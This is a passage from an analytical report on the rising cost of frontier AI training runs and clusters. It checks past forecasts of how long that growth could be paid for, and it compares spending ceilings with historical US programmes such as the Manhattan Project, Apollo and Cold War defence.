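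Price-performance may improve more slowly in the next few years because of the cost of memory. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor, makes up 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, assumes that the cost of an operation will fall by 25 per cent a year, or by only 10 per cent in a shortage, which is equivalent to price-performance growth of 33 or 11 per cent. It also assumes that compute will grow only 2.5 times a year, half the recent rate. Even so, the cost of a frontier run rises from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion in a shortage. Epoch AI's price data stop at the end of 2025, too early to test whether a memory shortage slows the fall in costs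 this much.

### The price of the largest clusters

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 systems and fitted trends to 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. The purchase price of the hardware grew by a factor of 1.9 each year. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues expected nine in ten of their cost figures to be within a factor of three of the true value.

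If the trend holds, the leading cluster's hardware will cost $50 billion in mid-2028 and $200 billion in mid-2030. The 2030 cluster would draw 9 gigawatts, and its building and facilities would add about $90 billion. The largest sites are ahead of this schedule. For June 2027, the trend implies a 1-gigawatt cluster with $25 billion of hardware, or about $35 billion with the facility. Epoch AI already lists the New Carlisle data centre, used by Amazon and Anthropic, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. The largest sites may be ahead partly because government machines, which dominated the early data, grew more slowly than company ones. Pilz and colleagues note that extrapolating from company systems alone would give higher figures.

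The cost of training runs has grown faster than the cost of clusters, largely because runs have become longer. If a run takes twice as long on the same cluster, its amortised cost doubles while the price of the cluster stays the same. Each year, cluster costs have grown 1.9 times and the length of runs 1.4 times. Multiplying the two gives about 2.7, which is within the confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9 that Cottier and colleagues found for run costs. Pilz and colleagues also attribute the gap to rising staff costs, but these cannot explain it, since the growth rate of 2.4 times a year for run costs covers only hardware and energy. The gap also depends on which systems are included. In Cottier and colleagues' data, the purchase price of the hardware rose 2.5 times a year, about as fast as the amortised cost.

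Run costs cannot keep growing faster than cluster costs forever. If runs kept getting longer at the same rate, the largest would last 16 months by 2030, longer than developers are likely to find worthwhile. Once runs stop getting longer, clusters will have to grow faster to keep training compute on its trend. Also, if run costs kept growing 3.5 times a year and cluster costs 1.9 times, the value used up by one run would exceed the price of the largest cluster in about 2030, which is impossible for a run on a single cluster.

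Confusing the two costs distorts estimates of how long the growth can last. Carey assumed that a technology company could spend $20 billion. The price of the leading cluster was $7 billion in March 2025 and, growing 1.9 times a year, would pass that limit in late 2026. The amortised cost of the largest run was $490 million in July 2025 and, growing 3.5 times a year, would not pass it until mid-2028. Carey based the limit on yearly research budgets, so it is better suited to amortised costs. A limit on how much cash a company can raise should apply to the price of the cluster.

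### What a frontier run costs now

Grok 4 is the most expensive model with a detailed public estimate. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. At rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, the run cost about $490 million. Epoch AI got the same figure by depreciating the chips and adding $25 million to $62 million for 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The match suggests that the hourly price is about right, but both methods rely on the same estimate of chip-hours, which could be far off because xAI's public statements were often vague.

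No later model has a clearly higher cost estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, and in July 2026 the record was still only about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. If one did, that run has not appeared in the public estimates.

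If costs kept rising after Grok 4, the largest run by December 2026, disclosed or not, would have cost $1.7 billion at the older growth rate of 2.4 times a year, or $2.9 billion at 3.5 times a year. *Memory Scarcity* gives a slightly lower figure of $1.5 billion for 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?*, drawing partly on a consultancy's figures, estimates that training programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and projects costs of $1 billion to $3 billion per model only in late 2027. The best estimate for the largest documented run is about $500 million, and an undisclosed run in late 2026 could plausibly have cost $1 billion to $3 billion.

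Many leading models cost far less to train than Grok 4, because most of those released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a run with three times GPT-4's compute would cost about $60 million.

Staying at the frontier costs much more than any single run. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, ten times the roughly $500 million its final runs cost. That ratio is much higher than the 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues used for a single model, partly because OpenAI's total includes basic research and models it never released. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025, out of total expenses that Epoch AI puts at about $9.7 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend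 $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026. A $3 billion training run would be 6 per cent of that.

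## Calculating how long the growth can be paid for

Several companies could easily afford a $1 billion training run. But if the cost of the largest run grew 3.5-fold each year from that level, it would reach $43 billion after three years and $525 billion after five. The present cost and its growth rate are enough to calculate when the largest run would reach a given spending ceiling. Researchers have published such calculations since 2018, and enough time has passed to check most of them.

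### The formula

Suppose the largest run costs P today and its cost multiplies by g every year. After t years it will cost P × gᵗ, and it reaches a ceiling S when P × gᵗ = S. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives the number of years left:

t = log(S ÷ P) ÷ log g

The cost of the largest training run grows each year by a factor g, the yearly growth in training compute divided by the yearly growth in price-performance. This division becomes a subtraction when growth is measured in orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and price-performance by 0.17, so cost rises by 0.53 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold every 1.9 years. At that rate, cost would reach a ceiling 1,000 times its present level, which is three orders of magnitude higher, in 3 ÷ 0.53 = 5.7 years.

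Doubling the spending ceiling, or halving the estimate of the present cost, adds only one doubling time of the cost, about seven months at current rates. An analyst who sets the ceiling ten times too high is therefore wrong by less than two years. An error in the growth rate matters more because it scales the whole period up or down.

The formula treats the ceiling as fixed, but a ceiling set as a share of GDP rises with the economy. Dividing g by the economy's growth factor before taking the logarithm corrects for this, though the difference is small. If costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and the economy grows 3 per cent, a wait of 4.6 years becomes about six weeks longer. The formula also assumes that costs grow at full speed until they reach the ceiling and then stop, whereas investors would probably become reluctant well before that point.

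### Carey's calculation

In 2018, Carey started from OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, which means compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of compute had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but more recently only every 12 years. Allowing for these two rates, Carey concluded that the cost of the largest training run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, or roughly five- to eightfold a year.

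Estimating the present cost took more guesswork. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said that the hardware used for AlphaGo Zero cost as much as $35 million, but DeepMind used it for other projects too. At the public price of $6.50 an hour for Google's chips, the final run would also have cost $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's internal costs were about a tenth of that. From these figures, Carey estimated that the whole experiment, including preliminary runs, cost between $3 million and $30 million, and settled on $10 million. Choosing either end of the range would have moved the final answer by only six to nine months.

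The ceiling for the United States government, $200 billion, was 20,000 times the cost at the time, or 4.3 orders of magnitude higher. At 1.1 to 1.4 years per order of magnitude, spending would reach that ceiling in about 5 to 6 years. The $20 billion ceiling for a technology company was 3.3 orders of magnitude above the cost at the time, which gives about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The government could spend ten times as much as a company, but this would pay for only about one more year of growth.

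Carey's footnotes contain a small error. In orders of magnitude, the yearly growth in cost is the yearly growth in compute, which is 1.03, minus the yearly fall in the price of compute. Carey used 0.97 instead of 1.03, but 0.97 is the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold. With the correct figure, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, so the government could pay for the growth for 4.5 to 5.5 years and a company for 3.5 to 4.2. The error barely changes the result because the two numbers are almost equal when compute grows about tenfold a year. At today's slower growth they are further apart, and the same error would make the result meaningless.

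Carey also considered specialised chips that would make computation 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the usual improvement. With these chips, the growth could be paid for 3.4 to 4.2 years longer. This extends the longest estimate for the government to about 10 years, the upper end of Carey's overall range of 3.5 to 10 years.

These were upper limits, since the growth could end sooner if AI research proved less useful than investors hoped. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more optimistic and told a House of Representatives committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing kinds of hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction. By then, companies would already have been unable to afford the growth, and the government could have afforded at most another year of it.

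### Faster and slower versions of the trend

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the calculation for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. They assumed that compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5 times a year. They priced it at the rental rate of Google's TPU v3 chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips ran constantly at full speed. On this trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would need just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million.

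Lohn and Musser first assumed that prices would stay constant, and compared the projected cost of a training run with the cost of large scientific projects. By October 2022 a run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American laser-fusion laboratory that cost $3.5 billion. By May 2023 it would cost more than the $13.25 billion spent on finding the Higgs boson, and by October 2024 it would exceed the yearly cost of the Apollo program as a share of GDP. In June 2026 it would exceed the GDP of the United States. They concluded that the trend would have to break within two or three years, if it had not already done so.

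Cheaper chips would only briefly delay the point at which a training run costs as much as American GDP. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, that point would come in November 2026, five months later than with constant prices. If it doubled every two years, it would come in May 2027. Even then, the cost would grow more than eightfold a year, because compute would grow by a factor of 11.5 a year and compute per dollar by a factor of only 1.41.

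The ceiling had just as little effect on the result. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's yearly cost at 2.2 per cent of GDP, four times NASA's share in its peak year of 1966. At 11.5-fold growth a year, a training run's cost quadruples in less than seven months, so using NASA's share would have moved the date from October 2024 to about March 2024.

The supply of chips set a separate limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, entered data centres each year. If training compute had kept growing on trend, a single model finished at the end of 2025 would have needed every accelerator in every cloud data centre for three years. If the true supply had been ten times their estimate, developers would have reached the same limit only a year later. They also thought that data traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle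 to larger models, because developers had to split each model across hundreds of chips that constantly exchange results.

Epoch AI reran Carey's calculation in 2022 with compute doubling every six months instead of every 3.5. It set out three scenarios:

| Scenario | Time for price to fall tenfold | Extra time from specialised chips | Years until growth slows | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 12 years | very little | 8 | 75% |
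| Middle | 7 years | 3 years | 12 | 20% |
| Optimistic | 4 years | 6 years | 18 | 5% |

These results follow from Carey's starting cost and government spending ceiling, which are 4.3 orders of magnitude apart. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by 0.60 orders of magnitude a year. In the pessimistic scenario, cheaper chips offset 0.08 of that, so the cost of training grows by 0.52 orders of magnitude a year and reaches the ceiling in about 8 years. Carey got about 5 years with the same price trend and ceiling, so the slower growth in compute adds about three years.

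In Epoch AI's simulations, training compute kept growing after these periods, but its growth gradually slowed to the pre-2010 rate of doubling about every 20 months. The median projection for the largest run of 2030 was 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range from 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹.

### The calculation with current figures

The table below assumes that the largest run now costs $1 billion, the low end of the estimate for an undisclosed run in late 2026. It shows how many years it would take for the cost of the largest run to reach each of four shares of American GDP, which is about $32 trillion. The shares correspond roughly to American spending on the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Cold War defence.

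| Yearly growth in cost | 0.4% of GDP ($128 billion) | 1% ($320 billion) | 4.5% ($1.4 trillion) | 15% ($4.8 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 7.6 | 9.0 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| 2.4× | 5.5 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| 2.8× | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| 3.5× | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 4.4× | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

Each growth rate has some support. The highest is the most that Epoch AI's confidence intervals for compute and price-performance allow, and 3.5 is Epoch AI's current estimate of growth in the cost of training. The rate of 2.8 comes from *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024), which covers the largest AI models. Cottier and colleagues measured 2.4 for frontier runs since 2016. The lowest rate is close to what the *Memory Scarcity* scenario implies without a shortage.

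If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, the largest run would reach 1 per cent of GDP in mid-2031 and 15 per cent in the autumn of 2033. Raising the ceiling almost 40-fold, from 0.4 to 15 per cent of GDP, would extend the growth by less than three years. Slowing growth to 2.4-fold a year would give a developer limited to 1 per cent of GDP two more years, as many as raising the ceiling twelvefold would at the faster rate. If costs grew 1.9-fold a year, that developer could keep going for nine years, longer than a developer with 15 per cent of GDP to spend could at 3.5-fold growth.

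The other inputs matter less. If the largest run now costs $500 million, every figure in the 3.5-fold row rises by 0.6 years, and if it costs $3 billion, every figure falls by 0.9 years. Using a GDP of $30 trillion instead of $32 trillion would lower each figure in that row by less than three weeks.

The faster chips improve per dollar, the more slowly the cost of training runs grows. If compute kept growing fivefold a year and chips stopped improving per dollar, cost would also grow fivefold a year, and the largest run would reach 1 per cent of GDP in 3.6 years. If price-performance instead improved tenfold every four years, the faster of Carey's two rates, it would take about 5.6 years. If hardware suddenly became 1,000 times cheaper, that would add 5.5 years at 3.5-fold annual growth. This is more than the 3.4 to 4.2 years Carey calculated, because developers would now take longer to use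 up the saving.

If current trends continued, a developer's total spending on compute would reach these ceilings years before the cost of any single run did. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. It puts Anthropic's growth at four times a year and OpenAI's at three. At that rate, Anthropic's spending would reach 1 per cent of American GDP in a year and a half. OpenAI, which planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, would get there in about 1.7 years. Customers pay for part of this compute, so the totals are not purely a research expense like Carey's hypothetical $200 billion experiment. But a limit on how much cash a company can raise applies to all of its compute spending.

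### Why the 2018 trend never reached its ceiling

On Carey's figures, the cost of the largest training run would have passed $20 billion in 2022 or early 2023 and $200 billion between mid-2023 and mid-2024. GPT-4's final run actually cost about $40 million. Even Grok 4, in 2025, cost only about $490 million, or 2.5 per cent of the $20 billion that Carey thought a company could afford.

Training compute stopped growing at the 2018 rate long before money ran out. It rose about 3,100-fold in the seven and three-quarter years between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, or 2.8 times a year, compared with about 11 times a year in Carey's calculation. The average is low partly because compute barely grew between 2017 and 2020. If the compute used in the largest run had kept doubling every 3.5 months from the date of Carey's analysis, it would have matched Grok 4's by the end of 2021.

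The cost grew even more slowly. Starting from Carey's estimate of about $3 million for AlphaGo Zero's final run, the cost of the largest documented run grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year up to Grok 4, instead of five to eight. If Carey had assumed that compute grew by a factor of 2.8 a year and changed nothing else, the cost would have reached the government's ceiling in 12 to 22 years, instead of 5 or 6.

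Carey's main conclusion was nevertheless correct. It set an upper limit on how long compute could keep growing tenfold a year, and that growth ended sooner. The limit was not a forecast that AI developers would run out of money in the early 2020s. Brockman's prediction was wrong. Five more years of doubling every 3.5 months would have increased compute about 145,000-fold, but GPT-4, released almost five years after Carey's analysis, used only about 125 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

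Carey's ceiling for companies also turned out to be too low, at least as a limit on their total spending. Carey based it on their research budgets, and companies have invested far more than that in computing. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, an average of $76 billion each. Analysts expected roughly double that in 2026. This money pays for data centres that serve many purposes over several years, so it does not show that any firm would spend $76 billion on one model.

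Lohn and Musser had less excuse for using the old growth rate, because they had evidence that it no longer applied. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, less than a fifth of the 20,000 that the trend implied for its release date. They estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need 42,000 petaflop/s-days and cost $19.2 million. If a developer had released one in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend. They cited both cases as signs of a slowdown, yet their cost projections still started from a hypothetical $450 million model, more than 20 times as expensive as the trillion-parameter model.

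Lohn and Musser's estimates were more accurate when they didn't rely on the 3.4-month trend. They used OpenAI's equations for how much compute a model of a given size needs, and estimated that a successor to GPT-3 with 100 times as many parameters would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. GPT-4 took about 230,000 petaflop/s-days and would have cost roughly $80 million at rental prices. The trend would have implied a model about 80 times larger than GPT-4 by GPT-4's release date.

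Lohn and Musser were right that compute could not keep growing 11.5-fold a year, but they underestimated how much growth was still affordable at a slower rate. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on large increases in compute. Developers improved their algorithms, but they also increased the compute of the largest training run more than 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

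Epoch AI's 2022 projection, by contrast, was too low. By July 2025, Grok 4 had already reached the bottom of the range projected for 2030. Even if the compute used in the largest training run grew only fourfold a year from there, it would reach 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030, above the top of the range. This is probably partly because the six-month doubling time was for milestone models in general, and compute for the largest models grew somewhat faster. Epoch AI had presented the figures as an extrapolation of past trends and did not expect them to be particularly good predictions.

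### Cotra's forecast of spending

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a report on when developers could afford enough compute to train an AI system that would transform the economy. To do this, she had to forecast how much they would spend on the largest training run. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out the assumptions behind her forecast and quotes her reasons for them.

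Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, in 2020 dollars. Spending would have to double about every six months to reach that amount, which seemed consistent with recent growth and with what companies such as Google could afford. Cotra thought excitement about deep learning was high enough for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run even if it brought in little revenue at first. The forecast also covered unpublished models. Cotra guessed that the largest of these was already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II.

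Cotra expected spending to grow much more slowly after 2025, reaching $100 billion on a single run by 2040. Cotra based this figure on an estimate of how much a large technology company could raise if it expected to build a transformative system. The biggest firms held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and had market values of around $1 trillion. Cotra thought that a firm could borrow 10 to 50 per cent of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion, and that AI companies would grow as a share of the economy. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might cost two to ten times as much as the compute for the final run, which left about $100 billion for that run. A hundredfold rise over 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, and the model used a doubling time of 2.5 years.

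Cotra capped long-run spending at 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest national economy, after looking at the cost of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. On these assumptions, spending would reach the cap some time in the 2040s and then grow with that economy, at about 3 per cent a year.

Cotra's forecast for 2025 was too high by a factor of about 2.4, since Grok 4's training run cost a little over $400 million in 2020 dollars. With costs growing 3.5 times a year, that is an error of only about eight months. Cotra's more cautious alternative, $300 million, was slightly too low. Early growth was slower than Cotra expected. Cotra thought it quite likely that a developer would complete an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but GPT-4, which cost about that much at rental prices, did not appear until March 2023. In 2022, after technology shares had fallen sharply, Cotra lowered the chance of a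 $1 billion run by 2025. This revision was in the right direction, although the reason for it soon disappeared as investment in AI surged.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also judges that Cotra came close on both spending and the price of compute. It says the report's main error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, when they improved by about 200 per cent.

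It is too early to tell whether the slowdown Cotra expected after 2025 has happened. Some evidence on single runs suggests it has. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company trained a model in 2025 with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5. In July 2026, Poleg still put the costliest known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But if the largest runs have stopped growing as fast, a shortage of money is an unlikely cause. Cotra expected an AI company to be able to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one project by about 2040, and the biggest technology firms were already investing on roughly that scale in 2026, though in computing of all kinds. Companies may be getting better returns from experiments, post-training and serving customers than from a larger final run.

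Dario Amodei's estimate of nearly $1 billion for a single run in 2024 also looks too high. According to Cottier and colleagues, he expected the cost to reach up to $10 billion within two more years. That tenfold rise works out to about 3.2 times a year, well within the measured range, so his error was mainly in the starting cost.

### The superforecasters' $35 million

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions, and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. One question asked them to predict the compute cost of the most expensive AI experiment as of the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million. The median of their 5th percentile estimates was $10 million,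 and the median of their 95th percentile estimates was $70 million. Only about 30 superforecasters answered the question.

Their forecasts for later years were even more cautious. Hadshar calculates that the medians for 2024 and 2050 imply spending would double every 8.4 years and reach only about $300 million by 2050, a figure Grok 4 passed in 2025.

OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament closed. Its final training run cost about $40 million by the amortised method, which is above the median forecast, and about $80 million at rental prices, which is above the 95th percentile. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, may well have had the most expensive training run completed by the end of 2024. At $2 per chip-hour, Epoch AI's estimates of its hardware and training time imply it cost $170 million to $790 million, or 5 to 23 times the superforecasters' median.

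Many of the superforecasters started from the cost of existing models and multiplied it by a modest factor. Some wrote that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, noting that AlphaZero in 2017 and PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, had cost similar amounts. But DeepMind's game-playing systems were a misleading baseline for language models, which had started out costing far less to train.

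Carey's analysis may have lowered the forecasts too. One team cited it as evidence that the growth could not last many more years, noting that if the trend continued, a training run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could afford. This limit was a good reason to reject a $200 billion forecast, but it was little help in judging whether spending could rise from $10 million to several hundred million. Other teams pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or to new research suggesting that developers would run out of text to train larger models on.

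Hadshar suggests the forecasters may have overlooked that the question also counted unreleased models. If secret runs cost two to eight times as much, as Cotra guesses, the median would rise to between $70 million and $280 million. That would explain at most part of the error, since GPT-4, a released model, had already exceeded the forecast.

Participants underestimated AI progress on other questions as well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent, to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the existing trend.

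An extrapolation of training costs would have worked well if it had used the right trend. One team cited $4.6 million as the cost of GPT-3, and by early 2022 researchers had found that compute was doubling every six months. If price-performance improved tenfold every seven years, as in Epoch AI's middle scenario, costs would grow about 2.9 times a year and reach roughly $540 million by the end of 2024, within the range for GPT-4.5. Carey's growth rates would have given $8 billion to $45 billion from the same starting point.

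## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Cold War defence as spending benchmarks

Forecasters have mostly based their spending ceilings on past US spending. Carey and Cotra both chose 1 per cent of GDP with the Manhattan Project and Apollo in mind. But published shares for each programme differ by a factor of two or more, mainly because authors count different spending or use different denominators. The clearest measure is the peak-year share, which is a programme's spending in its most expensive year divided by that year's GDP.

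### The Manhattan Project

The United States spent $2.2 billion on the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In its peak year the project took 1 per cent of federal outlays and 0.4 per cent of GDP.

A note in the report gives the peak year as 1946, which cannot be right. The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* put federal outlays in fiscal 1946 at 24.8 per cent of GDP, so 1 per cent of outlays was 0.25 per cent of GDP. The two shares are consistent for fiscal 1943 to 1945, when outlays were 42 to 44 per cent of GDP. Brookings, a research institute that audited the cost of American nuclear weapons, names 1944 as the year of highest spending. Federal outlays were $91 billion that year, so at 1 per cent the project spent about $0.9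 billion, roughly 40 per cent of its total cost.

The often quoted figure of 1 per cent of GDP for the Manhattan Project comes from a 2017 report by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center. They put the cost at $2 billion, or 0.9 per cent of GDP in 1945. Carey treated this as peak annual spending, although it is a three-year total that averages only 0.3 per cent a year. The total could be a fair guide to what a government might spend on an AI project over three years, but it is more than twice too high for a single year.

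Some comparisons mix one year's spending with the total for a whole project. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* lists the Second World War at 37.8 per cent of GDP, the Manhattan Project at 0.9 per cent and Apollo at 0.7 per cent. The war figure is for 1944 alone, whereas the Manhattan Project figure matches the cost of the whole project. Measured over one year, the Manhattan Project would rank below Apollo in that table.

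### Apollo

Apollo cost $19.4 billion between fiscal 1960 and 1973. NASA's funding peaked in fiscal 1966 at 0.55 per cent of GDP. Apollo received $3.0 billion of that, or 0.4 per cent of GDP. The Congressional Research Service uses the Apollo figure, while Carey uses the NASA figure, rounded to 0.5 per cent.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts NASA's spending at the height of Apollo at about 0.8 per cent of GDP. GDP in fiscal 1966, which began in July 1965, was about $756 billion, so NASA would have spent about $6 billion, compared with $4.5 billion of funding. The two figures can differ because an agency also spends money granted in earlier years. Spending of $6 billion is plausible, since the budget category for space, general science and technology came to $6.7 billion.

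Lohn and Musser probably confused GDP with federal outlays when they put Apollo at 2.2 per cent of GDP, because the programme took 2.2 per cent of federal outlays in its peak year.

Allen and Chan divided the total cost of the Manhattan Project by US GDP in 1945. The same calculation for Apollo, using 1966 GDP, gives 2.4 per cent. The two programmes took about the same share of GDP in their peak years, but Apollo's total is more than twice as large by this measure because it lasted longer. Carey's comparison of 1 per cent for the Manhattan Project with 0.5 per cent for NASA wrongly suggests that the Manhattan Project was the heavier burden.

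### Nuclear weapons after 1945

Carey also wrote that spending on nuclear weapons ran at 4.5 per cent of GDP for several years after the Second World War. This figure comes from multiplying two numbers given by Allen and Chan: the 30 per cent of defence spending that went to nuclear weapons on average from 1947 to 1952, and the 15 per cent of GDP that went to defence in 1952. But 1952 was far from typical, because the Korean War had sharply raised the defence budget.

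In the *Historical Tables*, defence spending was 5.5 per cent of GDP in fiscal 1947, 3.5 per cent in 1948, 4.8 per cent in 1949, 5.0 per cent in 1950, 7.4 per cent in 1951 and 13.2 per cent in 1952. The average is 6.6 per cent, and 30 per cent of that is 2.0 per cent of GDP, less than half of Carey's figure. For 1948 alone, the same calculation gives about 1 per cent.

US spending on nuclear weapons also averaged about 2 per cent of GDP over the much longer period from 1940 to 1996. Stephen Schwartz, who edited the 1998 Brookings book *Atomic Audit*, reports in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (1998) that the United States spent nearly $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons in those years, in 1996 dollars, or $98 billion a year on average. That was about 11 per cent of all federal outlays, according to *The Price of Victory in Cold War Is $5.8 Trillion*, a 1998 article from the American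 Institute of Physics. Federal outlays were between 14 and 24 per cent of GDP in most of those years, so nuclear weapons took roughly 2 per cent of GDP. By the article's totals, they also made up 29 per cent of all military spending, close to Allen and Chan's 30 per cent for the early years.

The true share may have been higher in the 1950s. Schwartz calls the total a minimum, because the government never tracked these costs and the researchers had to guess how much of the cost of the ordinary army, navy and air force to include. They counted 15 per cent but suspected that the real figure for the 1950s and 1960s might approach 50 per cent. In 1953 alone, the government committed almost as much money to producing nuclear materials as it had spent on the entire Manhattan Project. Spending on nuclear weapons may therefore have reached 4 per cent of GDP or more for a year or two around 1953,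 but there is little evidence that the country sustained a level of 4.5 per cent.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as nuclear spending. In 1951 Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, said that atomic weapons took only three cents of each military dollar. That would have been about 0.2 per cent of GDP. He counted only the Atomic Energy Commission's budget and left out military research and the bombers that would carry the weapons. Using Allen and Chan's 30 per cent instead gives 2.2 per cent of GDP for the same year, ten times as much.

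### Defence budgets in war and peace

Total US defence spending is a much higher benchmark than any single programme. It reached 37.8 per cent of GDP in fiscal 1944 and 14.2 per cent in fiscal 1953, at the end of the Korean War. Allen and Chan give 15 per cent for 1952, slightly more than the official tables show for any Cold War year. Defence spending fell to about 10 per cent of GDP in the second half of the 1950s. *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*, a table from the *Economic Report of the President*, shows it rising again from 4.9 per cent in 1980 to 6.2 per cent in 1986, under Ronald Reagan. By 1999 it had fallen to 3.0 per cent.

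The Congressional Budget Office's *By the Numbers* (2026) puts US defence spending at 2.8 per cent of GDP in 2026, or $885 billion, compared with a 50-year average of 4.1 per cent. It projects that the share will fall to 2.4 per cent by 2036.

Revisions to GDP change the older shares slightly. The *Historical Tables* put all federal outlays in 1944 at 43.6 per cent of GDP, while the newer *Introduction to the Historical Tables* gives 42.7 per cent. A similar correction would lower the wartime defence peak to about 37 per cent.

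The table below shows how each share is calculated and what it would amount to in a $32 trillion economy, about the size of the US economy today.

| Benchmark | Spending counted | Divided by | Share | Equivalent today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | about $0.9 billion | GDP of fiscal 1944, $209 billion | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| Manhattan Project, three years | $2 billion | GDP of 1945, $221 billion | 0.9% | $290 billion |
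| Apollo alone, peak year | $3.0 billion | GDP of 1966, $815 billion | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| NASA, Carey's figures | $4.5 billion | GDP of 1966, $815 billion | 0.55% | $176 billion |
| NASA, Epoch AI's share | about $6 billion (implied) | GDP of fiscal 1966, $756 billion | 0.8% | $256 billion |
| Apollo, total cost | $19.4 billion | GDP of 1966, $815 billion | 2.4% | $760 billion |
| Nuclear weapons, Carey's figure | 30% of defence spending | GDP of 1952, with defence at 15% | 4.5% | $1.4 trillion |
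| Nuclear weapons, 1947 to 1952 | 30% of defence spending | GDP of each year, then averaged | 2.0% | $640 billion |
| Defence, Second World War | $79.1 billion | GDP of fiscal 1944, $209 billion | 37.8% | $12.1 trillion |
| Defence, Korean War | $52.8 billion | GDP of fiscal 1953, $373 billion | 14.2% | $4.5 trillion |

### One training run or the whole build-out

Most of the money for the atomic bomb went into factories. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks down the $1.89 billion the project had cost by the end of 1945. About 80 per cent went to the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, received 4 per cent. One uranium plant at Oak Ridge, K-25, cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos. Across the whole project, 73 per cent of spending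 was on "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off costs, and the rest was on operations. Wellerstein suggests that the project was more about industrial production than scientific research.

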